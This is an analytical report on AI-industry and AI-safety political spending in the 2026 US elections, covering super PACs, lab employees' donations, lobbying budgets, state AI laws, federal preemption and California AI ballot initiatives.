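The network spent through Think Big, its Democratic arm, and American Mission, its Republican one. Building the Future, a super PAC with close links to the network, appeared in the last weeks of the campaign. A separate group, Alliance for a Better Future, supported Republicans friendly to the industry.

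Public First used a similar structure. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and a third committee works with both parties. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his own money to a super PAC. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reported the gift in July. Until then the largest named individual donor was Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000. Cohen told Transformer that using a nonprofit to shield some donors "seems pretty standard". Gifts of this size account for a small part of what the network spent, so the public still does not know who paid for much of it.

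Smaller committees also joined the safety side. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of Ripple, funded You Can Push Back, which works mainly on AI regulation. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street funded Dream NYC, which supported Alex Bores. Its first donor was Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee, who gave $50,000.

Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and belongs to New York's effective altruist community, told Curi (2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*) that he had watched crypto donors influence most candidates' positions in 2024. Leading the Future's early fundraising then helped prompt him to start giving. He gave to candidates in both parties who seemed open to taking AI risks seriously. Other donors likewise told Curi that they cared less about party or particular policies than about industry money silencing candidates.

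### Capped gifts from lab employees

Some safety donors gave money directly to candidates, within the $7,000 cap per candidate. Transformer counted 302 donations from Anthropic employees in FEC data, worth more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026. The average donor gave over $12,500, which implies about 70 donors, and the median donor gave $6,500. Three donors gave more than $146,000, $87,000 and $52,000, together about a third of the total.

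OpenAI employees made 162 donations worth over $300,000, and many of the largest donors appeared to work on safety. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, gave more than $24,000 to campaigns and also donated to Public First's party super PACs. AnthroPAC, the staff-funded committee, had collected $119,019 but had not yet chosen any candidates.

Two state legislators received about a third of the Anthropic employees' money. Bores got $186,000, and Scott Wiener, the California senator behind the state's main AI safety law, got more than $110,000. Employees of Coefficient Giving, Redwood Research and other safety organisations also gave to them.

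Seventy donors are far fewer than the thousand Scott Alexander had imagined, although the count stops in March and covers only lab staff. Their donations were also small next to the super PACs' spending. Even if a campaign's dollar buys three times as much airtime as a super PAC's, $186,000 buys only as much as about $560,000 in super PAC money, and Public First alone spent about $15 million on Bores.

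Airtime is only part of the value, however. Brendan Steinhauser, a political strategist who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Transformer that a campaign can spend its own money on staff and local organising and control what its advertisements say. An outside group can embarrass the candidate it is trying to help. He said candidates therefore want their own campaigns fully funded before getting help from a super PAC.

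### The New York 12th District primary

This safe Democratic seat in the middle of Manhattan came open because Jerrold Nadler was retiring after 34 years in Congress. The RAISE Act, a state law that Bores co-wrote, requires frontier labs to publish their safety protocols and disclose safety breaches.

Think Big spent just over $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, Rogelberg (2026) put the total from all safety super PACs at $19 million. The title is a little misleading about who paid, because Brockman gave in a personal capacity and Anthropic's gifts could not be used.

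Micah Lasher, a state assembly member like Bores, won on 23 June with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) reported that Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, came third with 10%.

The $27 million excludes the $10 million that Michael Bloomberg spent supporting Lasher. With Bloomberg's money included, outside donors spent about $18 million attacking Bores or promoting his main rival, and about $19 million promoting Bores. Bores lost to the favourite in a race where outside spending was roughly even, although the AI figures alone suggest he had a huge financial advantage.

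Voters had plenty of reasons to choose Lasher that had nothing to do with AI. He had been Governor Kathy Hochul's policy director, and both she and Nadler endorsed him. He presented himself as the most experienced candidate. Much of the campaign was about Israel, since the district has the largest Jewish population of any congressional district, although most of the leading candidates largely agreed on the issue.

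It is unclear whether Leading the Future's $8 million caused Bores's defeat. His vote share was ten points higher than Eric Neyman had forecast the previous October, and according to Jewish Insider, the AI spending had raised his profile as a leading advocate of regulation. Without the attacks, Bores might have done better, or he might have remained a little-known assemblyman and won a fifth of the vote. The harm from the attacks can't be separated from the benefit of the publicity, because Public First was also advertising in the race.

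The safety side also lost less than the result implies. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, and after winning he promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores. In his victory speech he said he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies". If he votes as Bores would have, the $19 million could at most have bought a member who knew the subject better and would spend more time on it.

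Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that both networks also wanted other politicians to learn from the race. Neither network got a clear result, because Bores lost to someone who agreed with him.

Leading the Future did not mount another attack of this size. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it for or against Bores. Only 5% of their direct spending up to late October went to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI systems that nobody had asked for. Public anger may well have made the networks cautious, but some decline was to be expected because outside money is most likely to matter in primaries.

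### What happened in November

Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, and 10 won. Leading the Future backed 48, and 41 had won when Bloomberg counted, with two races still uncalled.

Public First's best results were two Democratic victories. Wiener won a House seat in San Francisco. Manny Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's AI law, defeated the Republican incumbent Gabe Evans in the state's 8th district. Congress will have two members who have gotten AI laws through a state legislature.

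Leading the Future's allies spent more on a race in South Carolina, which Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, than on any other in the general election. They supported the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Gage found $3.2 million of this spending in FEC data, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives nearly $4.1 million including the primary runoff, and Stan reported $4.8 million. The figures may differ because the trackers recorded late filings at different times.

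The table lists seven general election races in which AI groups had backed or attacked a candidate, in several cases only during the primary.

| Race | AI groups' role | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's allies spent $3.2–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future spent $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R); Guardrails Alliance opposed him | Flint lost |
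| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future spent $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her in the general | Buckhout lost |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future spent over $300,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) in the primary; Public First backed Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th | Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); You Can Push Back spent $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary | Rutinel won |
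| Alabama 2nd | Public First spent $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First spent $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |

The Republican lost six of the seven races, regardless of which network had supported them. Alliance for a Better Future also backed losing Republicans, spending about $1 million in the Michigan Senate race, $810,000 in Maine and $171,000 in Iowa.

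### Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together

Two newer groups focused on defeating candidates. Guardrails Alliance started in June 2026 and said it aimed to counter networks like Leading the Future. By mid-October its super PAC and 501(c)(4) had together raised $11.7 million from AI-industry employees, teachers' and professors' unions, and others. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy lead the second group, Tomorrow Together.

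Gage calls both groups AI populists. They worry mostly about who controls AI, while Public First's donors worry about catastrophes that advanced systems might cause. The two groups are therefore allies of AI safety donors on some laws but not necessarily on others. A safety donor who gives to Guardrails Alliance also funds a wider campaign against the technology industry.

In October, the advocacy arm of Guardrails Alliance openly threatened politicians with "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety rules, according to Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*. Curi (2026) reported the same day, in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, that the group's super PAC would target members of both parties in competitive districts.

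Every candidate the two groups opposed in the general election lost. Tomorrow Together opposed six Republicans: Senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, and four House members. Guardrails Alliance opposed Husted, Flint, Buckhout, the Arizona Republican Jay Feely and one Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles. Gage counts this as 11 for 11, but both groups opposed Husted, so there were ten candidates. Nine were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Husted faced the well-known Sherrod Brown, and Buckhout was running against a sitting Democrat.

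A swing against Republicans cannot explain Gomez's defeat. Think Big had endorsed him but given him no money, according to The New Republic. The Congressional Hispanic Caucus's campaign committee defended him as an advocate of AI safeguards, and other Democrats warned that attacks on Democrats could help elect Republicans less willing to regulate. But Gomez was already vulnerable, having won only about 51% of the vote against another Democrat in 2022. The attack may have been enough to defeat him without worrying more secure incumbents.

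Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, told Curi before the vote that the test was whether industry-backed opponents of regulation lost and whether people clearly saw the money as a central reason. The second condition matters more for deterrence, but politicians will find it easy to blame the losses on the national swing.

### Why the win rates prove little

Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First won 59%, but most of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won without help. Stan cited a WIRED report that the Leading the Future network spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. It lost all three competitive general election races it entered, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina.

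Public First's lower win rate comes partly from backing Republicans in competitive districts. Four of them lost, two in Texas and one each in Alabama and Florida, while the Democrats it backed in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California won. In a Republican year, the same spending on the same candidates might have produced the opposite pattern, and Public First could then have claimed that its appeal to conservatives had worked.

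CNBC found that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, with one loss and two still to vote. Candidates backed by Public First had won 10 of 11 races, with Bores the only loss. These records are weak evidence that the money helped, because many of the candidates were incumbents, who rarely lose. The industry did worse in more open contests. Fortune (2026) reported in March that AI and crypto groups "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois primaries.

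Valerie Foushee's primary in North Carolina is a more plausible success. A Public First committee spent over $1.6 million supporting her against Nida Allam, a progressive challenger, and she narrowly won. In a close, low-turnout primary, that much advertising could have made the difference. If it did, it kept in office a legislator who already co-chaired the House Democrats' commission on AI. But nobody can say what Allam would have done about AI in Congress.

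A better test than the win rate would compare each candidate's margin with the margins of the same party's candidates in similar districts where no AI group spent, which none of these tallies does. Such a comparison would probably detect only a large effect, because one side has just 17 candidates and many of the other side's 48 are in uncontested races.

The effect of the money is also hard to separate from the effect of the issue itself. In June, Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, found that voters ranked AI 29th in importance among 39 issues, though it had risen faster than any other. By November, 56% of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The two polls asked different questions, and people are more likely to say an issue mattered when an exit poll names it. Even so, opinion moved a great deal during the campaign,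 and the communities that voted against new data centres, as they did almost everywhere, had local reasons to do so that did not come from super PACs.

### Winning candidates kept their own positions

Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship and then supported state AI regulations that the network's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's largest beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" and said AI "could also destroy our kids". His position is compatible with the kind of national framework Leading the Future says it wants, but does not commit him to light regulation.

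Other beneficiaries supported the network's positions more reliably. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom Think Big supported with nearly $600,000, said after the election that federal law should preserve American innovation and competitiveness. Andy Barr, the network's candidate for the Senate in Kentucky, endorsed federal preemption, but he had already done so in March and may have received the support for that reason.

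A super PAC cannot legally make a deal with a candidate, so a donor who wants a particular vote depends on the candidate's existing beliefs, gratitude or fear of the next election. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told Bloomberg that members would be "much more frightened" of going against voters on AI than of the industry's spending. That fear helps the safety side for now, but if voters came to worry more about jobs or electricity bills than about the most dangerous models, Public First could no more rely on it than Leading the Future could rely on Donalds.

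## Lobbying in the states and in Washington

Leading the Future's spending on Byron Donalds and Ben McAdams did not change their views on AI. A donor who cares about a particular law can instead pay lobbyists to try to persuade whoever holds office, including people the donor would never have helped elect.

### What lobbying buys

Access is the easiest effect to measure. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes a randomised experiment in which CREDO, a liberal advocacy group, asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members. All of those members had given money to campaigns, but CREDO told only about a third of the offices this. Of the offices told that the visitors were donors, 12.5% offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% of those told that the visitors were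 constituents.

The ratio is based on about three offices in one group and eight in the other, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger than five to one. The experiment also measured meetings, not how members voted. Kalla and Broockman could not tell whether the offices hoped for money or expected donors to be better informed and more likely to vote. But the visitors were ordinary donors, and the researchers suspected that rich donors would get even more access.

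The most quoted figure for the return on lobbying is 22,000%. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz calculated it in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* by studying a 2004 tax holiday that let American multinationals bring foreign profits home at a top rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. The 93 firms that lobbied for it spent $282.7 million and saved $62.5 billion, or about $220 for each dollar spent.

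This calculation counts the whole benefit as a return on lobbying, but firms that hadn't lobbied got the same low rate and brought home about 30% of the money. The drug maker Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion, so its lobbying would have paid for itself even if it had raised the chance of the tax break by only half a percentage point. Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor (2009) that nobody knew whether such a return was normal, because the direct benefit of lobbying is usually impossible to estimate.

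In a 2016 study of energy policy, Karam Kang tried to estimate the change in probability directly. Kang used data on the federal energy legislation of 2007–08 and the energy sector's lobbying on it to model how supporters and opponents decided what to spend. Lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law very slightly, but the average return was still above 130% because the policies were worth so much to the companies.

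*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, covered a broader range of issues. The researchers asked a random sample of Washington lobbyists what the lobbyists were working on, then followed the resulting 98 issues for up to four years each. Policy did not change at all on about six in ten of them. The side with more money did not win much more often than the other. One reason is that rich and poor groups often lobby on the same side, which evens out the resources between the sides. Another is that existing policy already reflects earlier fights, many of which wealthy interests won.

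A public cause may get much less from lobbying than Lilly did. Lilly kept its savings, while everyone shares the benefit of a safety law, so few people have a financial reason to pay for the lobbying. The tax holiday cost each taxpayer too little to provoke much opposition, but a safety law puts its costs on a handful of companies that can afford to fight it. Those companies are also defending existing policy, which usually stays in place.

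Kang's result is somewhat encouraging for safety donors, since a tiny increase in the chance of passing a law could be worth a lot if the law might prevent a catastrophe. But that reasoning would justify almost any spending, so donors still have to work out where a dollar raises the chance of passage most. That may differ between Congress and a state legislature.

### Who lobbies Washington, and for how much

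Federal law requires organisations that lobby to report their spending every quarter. The table converts the latest figures to a quarterly average.

| Organisation | Reported federal lobbying | Average per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million, July–September 2026 | $5.9 million |
| Google | About $6.5 million, January–June 2026 | $3.25 million |
| Apple | $3.1 million, July–September 2026 | $3.1 million |
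| Microsoft | About $5 million, January–June 2026 | $2.5 million |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million, July–September 2026 | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million, July–September 2026 | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million, July–September 2026 | $1.53 million |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | $2.81 million, April 2024 to January 2026 | About $0.4 million |
| Open Philanthropy Action Fund | $220,000, April–June 2026 | $0.22 million |
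| Center for AI Policy | $483,720, December 2023 to March 2025 | About $0.08 million |

Meta's figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), and Apple's comes from *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (UA.News, 2026). Google's and Microsoft's come from *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* (Digi.no), a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times story. The numbers for the safety side come from Legis1, which tracks lobbying filings.

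The seven companies spend about $20 million a quarter and the three safety organisations about $0.7 million, a ratio of almost 30 to one. The gap on AI safety itself is much smaller, partly because the companies also lobby on other issues. Apple, for example, lobbied on tariffs and age checks in app stores, and Nvidia on 6G networks. Other safety groups also lobby, and Anthropic supports some of the rules they want, so Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was exaggerating when he said that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

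The labs' lobbying is growing quickly. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million in the second quarter. Both spent more in the third, but their combined $3.64 million still comes to under $15 million a year at that rate. Safety donors could match that with a small part of what they spent on Alex Bores, though Baumgartner and his colleagues' findings give little reason to think that would be enough.

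Some published totals are too high. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog POGO, put combined lobbying spending by Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at $7.5 million for the third quarter, but the companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. POGO probably added the fees that outside lobbying firms reported, which the companies' totals already include. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributed the gap to the companies' different accounting methods, which make the companies harder to compare but cannot explain why POGO's total differs from the sum of their filings.

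Estimates for the whole industry are even rougher. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted 3,570 lobbyists who worked on AI that year, 26% of all federal lobbyists. Most of them also worked on other subjects, and many of their clients do not build AI.

### What the states passed and what they dropped

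State legislatures have passed the main American laws on frontier AI, usually by dropping the strongest parts of the original bills.

| Bill | Main provisions its supporters sought | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety plans, ability to shut a model down, outside audits, liability for catastrophic harm | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection, outside audits | Signed in September 2025, without the audits |
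| New York RAISE Act | Safety plans, incident reports, a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Signed in December 2025, without the ban |
| California SB 813 | Private certification of models in exchange for legal protection | Did not pass in 2025 |
| Utah HB 286 | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblowers' right to sue | Died in the state senate in 2026 |

Scott Wiener's SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its sponsors included Encode AI, then called Encode Justice, and the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi. In August 2024 Wiener dropped a proposed new state agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for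 changes like these, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered only the largest models, regardless of how they were used.

Nobody can say exactly what either side spent on the bill, because California's lobbying reports list the bills a client worked on but give only one spending total for the quarter.

A year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, which contained no new liability for catastrophic harm and no shutdown requirement. Large developers have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Frontier labs were already publishing similar safety frameworks, so the law mostly stops them from quietly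 abandoning the practice. This is useful, but much less so than a rule that could keep a dangerous model off the market.

New York also scaled back its bill. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million.

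State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, as he amended it in 2025, would have given AI developers a defence against some lawsuits if private bodies licensed by the state certified their models. The defence was meant to win the industry over. The nonprofit Fathom promoted the idea, while critics worried that developers could choose a lenient certifier.

States can also weaken a law after passing it. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which Manny Rutinel sponsored, dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. In May 2026, with lawsuits pending from Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department, Colorado replaced it with a law based mainly on notice to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends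 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### Why blocking is cheaper than passing

A bill usually has to survive a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, then the governor, so opponents need to win at only one of these steps to stop it.

Suppose a bill faces six such steps and has a 70% chance of passing each one. It becomes law about 12% of the time. If opponents' lobbyists halve its chance at one step, the overall figure falls to 6%, but if supporters' lobbyists make one step certain, it rises only to 17%. The 12% is close to the real rate for state AI bills in 2025. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 introduced and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Many of the failures, though, were duplicates or bills that nobody seriously tried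 to pass.

Utah's HB 286 is the clearest example of blocking a bill cheaply. Its author, the Republican Doug Fiefia, had won a House committee's approval without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill", and the bill died in the senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. The letter cost almost nothing. It carried weight because a Republican president was writing to a Republican legislature, an advantage that no lobbying budget could easily reproduce. Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary, by 69.5% to 30.5%, and plans to bring the bill back.

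The industry doesn't always succeed in blocking bills. CCIA opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a committee hearing and later asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it.

### The fight over federal preemption

The same advantage for blockers has so far protected state laws, because the industry needs Congress to act in order to override them.

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, which needed only 51 votes in the Senate. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was narrower than that margin suggests, since even Ted Cruz, the Texas senator who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise fell through and defeat was certain. The important opposition came earlier, from a smaller group of Republicans who had joined Democrats in resisting it. A second attempt, through the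 annual defence bill, failed that December.

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state law. By late November no court had ruled on the FTC's theory.

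Congress meanwhile tried to negotiate, and a June draft by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have suspended state laws on frontier models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states warned that technology companies would use the preemption clause to challenge other state measures in court.

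In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and it would bar states from imposing new duties on them for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Risk transparency and incident reporting are the core of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the bill Fiefia wanted in Utah. States would keep their rules on companies that use AI, child protection and state purchasing.

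After the midterms, Trahan changed the bill's most important clause. Her 19 November outline proposes "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one and leave stronger ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors.

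A floor removes much of the industry's reason to support the bill. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, said at a panel on 1 December that the goal was a "harmonized national approach" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If California could still go further than Congress, companies would have to follow both federal and California rules. CCIA claims that full preemption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which CCIA's economist assumed.

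### What the new Congress changes

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January 2027, which makes broad preemption much less likely. Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach the floor, and even with every Republican senator's support, a preemption bill would need 16 Democrats to reach 60 votes.

Passing strong federal rules remains difficult. Democrats are four votes short of 60 in the Senate. Trump can veto whatever passes, and his administration opposed much weaker rules in Utah. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone votes. Some committee chairs, defending their jurisdiction, have also lobbied against a special House panel on AI, which Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, had declined to rule out.

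Safety groups may therefore get more from Congress in 2027 through work that needs neither 60 votes nor a presidential signature. Committees can issue subpoenas and hold hearings, and they need staff who understand AI. Some of the new members and staff will want technical help. Providing it usually costs less than advertising, and help that takes no position on a bill often falls outside the legal limits on charities' lobbying. A bipartisan AI safety caucus with more than two dozen House members began in November. A law did look possible on export controls for AI chips, since House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill.

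### States first or Washington first

Supporters of state lobbying point out that states move faster than Congress. Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing its predecessor, while Congress has debated frontier AI rules for years without passing any. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments in November, which should make legislation easier in 2027. A developer cannot practically train a separate model for each state, so a safety rule in one large state may affect what the company does everywhere.

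State laws have also served as models for other legislation. The threshold of 10^26 calculations in California's law appears in Utah's bill and in the FRONTIER Act, and Utah also borrowed California's $500 million revenue line for the largest developers. This copying does not prove influence, because the same advocates worked in several places. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*, a critical article in a conservative outlet, reported that Encode AI and the Secure AI Project hired lobbyists in Nebraska within days of each other. But the copying does show that a small group can reuse its drafting and expertise, which makes lobbying in a second state cheaper than in the first.

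It is unclear how much cheaper state work is overall. State legislators usually have few staff, and a lobbyist who understands AI is more useful to a legislator who has no expert of her own. But the industry can also buy influence cheaply in the states, and Meta has set up super PACs for state races. The bills in the table suggest that safety groups can often get a law passed, though the industry can usually remove its most demanding parts.

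The first argument for lobbying in Washington is that one federal law could undo all this work in the states. Only the federal government can control chip exports or draw on classified intelligence about dangerous capabilities. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks federal law should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. National rules would also cover a lab that moved its operations out of California, although state laws can already reach companies that sell there.

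Congress could still preempt state AI laws, but events since 2025 have weakened this argument against state work. Preemption failed in a budget bill when Republicans controlled both chambers, and Democrats can now block it alone. State laws also give safety advocates something to bargain with. Trahan and Obernolte based their draft federal rules on state ones because the industry wanted those state laws gone. If Congress does preempt SB 53, the federal text will probably keep some of its contents.

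For 2027, this favours putting most new lobbying money into states, especially those where Democrats have just taken control and those where a Republican such as Fiefia will sponsor a bill. Advocates still need to spend enough in Washington to keep senators opposed to a clean preemption bill and to watch for preemption clauses that leaders slip into a defence or spending bill late in the year. The balance would shift if Trump became willing to sign a bill setting a federal floor, or if a court accepted the administration's claim that existing federal law overrides state laws.

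## Ballot measures

In 23 states, a group that cannot get a bill through the legislature can ask voters to pass it instead. Charities can support the ballot measure out of their lobbying allowance.

### From signatures to election day

An initiative is a proposal that citizens put on the ballot. California has allowed initiatives since 1911, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A proponent files the text with the state attorney general and pays a $2,000 fee, and the attorney general writes a title and summary for the petition. The proponent then has 180 days to collect signatures. A new statute needs 546,651 valid signatures, 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. An amendment to the state constitution needs 8%, or about 875,000. A simple majority of voters can pass either.

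A ballot measure campaign has to start in the autumn of the year before the election. For the November 2026 election, the secretary of state had to verify signatures by 25 June and advised campaigns to submit them by 17 April, or by 12 January if officials would need to check every one.

Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* put the average cost of a California initiative campaign in 2024 at nearly $8.5 million, or $15.08 per required signature. That works out to about 560,000 signatures, so the $8.5 million must cover only the petition drive. At $15.08 per signature, a statute would cost $8.2 million to qualify for the ballot and a constitutional amendment $13.2 million.

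The autumn campaign can cost far more. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart spent $200 million in 2020 on Proposition 22, which exempted them from giving their drivers full employment benefits. In 2026 a Google co-founder spent over $100 million against a one-off 5% tax on fortunes above $1 billion. *From data centers to abortion* (Javaid, 2026) reported that the vote on the tax was still too close to call two days after the election.

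Ballotpedia's *California Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Minors Initiative (2026)* counts 21 states that allow citizens to propose statutes. In nine of them, a proposal can go first to the legislature, which may pass it without a public vote. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counts 23 because it includes states where citizens can propose only constitutional amendments, such as Florida. New York has no statewide initiative process, so safety advocates there could not ask voters to restore the ban on unreasonably risky models that the governor removed from the RAISE Act.

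The United States has no federal ballot measures. The Constitution gives all federal lawmaking power to Congress, so only a constitutional amendment could create a national initiative process. Two senators proposed such an amendment in 1977, but Congress never voted on it.

### California's AI proposals

Between October 2025 and January 2026, proponents filed six AI initiatives in California. None reached the November ballot.

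| Filed | Proponent | Main terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October | Common Sense Media | No minors on certain chatbots; damages for harm to children; no phones during the school day | Merged with OpenAI's |
| 1 December | Poornima Ramarao and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | A state board able to reverse a research charity's conversion to a for-profit company | Not on the ballot |
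| 1 December | Alexander Oldham | A commission to license AI companies and approve increases in capability | Withdrawn |
| 1 December | Alexander Oldham | A commission to approve AI companies' plans for serving the public | Withdrawn |
| 5 December | OpenAI | Chatbots must tell minors they are AI and follow a suicide-prevention protocol | Merged with Common Sense Media's |
| 8 January | Common Sense Media and OpenAI | Age estimates, independent audits, limits on advertising and emotional manipulation | Not on the ballot |

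Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children's use of technology, proposed a ballot initiative after Governor Newsom vetoed a chatbot bill it had written. OpenAI's rival initiative largely repeated a law that Newsom had already signed, but each initiative contained a clause under which, if both passed, the one with more votes would cancel the other. A mild measure with a large advertising budget could therefore have cancelled a strong one that most voters also supported.

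OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals in January 2026. Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens' advocates join forces on California initiative* (2026) reported that the joint text dropped the school phone ban and a rule keeping minors off chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. It kept audits, with the results going to the attorney general. OpenAI pledged at least $10 million, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The News International's *OpenAI, Common Sense Media back AI safety ballot*. That would have paid for a petition for a statute but not for a constitutional amendment, and press accounts disagreed about which the measure was.

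Other child safety groups objected. According to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, two groups warned lawmakers that the measure would protect children only from "severe harms", excluding emotional distress, and would exempt AI companies from stronger state laws. John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy complained that Common Sense Media had negotiated with OpenAI without the groups it had been lobbying alongside.

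The legislature then passed its own bill, SB 1119, on 31 August. *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* (Novak, 2026) lists age checks, parental controls and independent audits among the bill's terms, all close to those of the merged measure. Newsom signed it on 10 September as Adam's Law, named after a California teenager who killed himself in 2025 after talking to ChatGPT. The law makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable steps against several kinds of harmful output, including emotionally manipulative replies, so it went further than the merged measure on the point that had worried the measure's critics.

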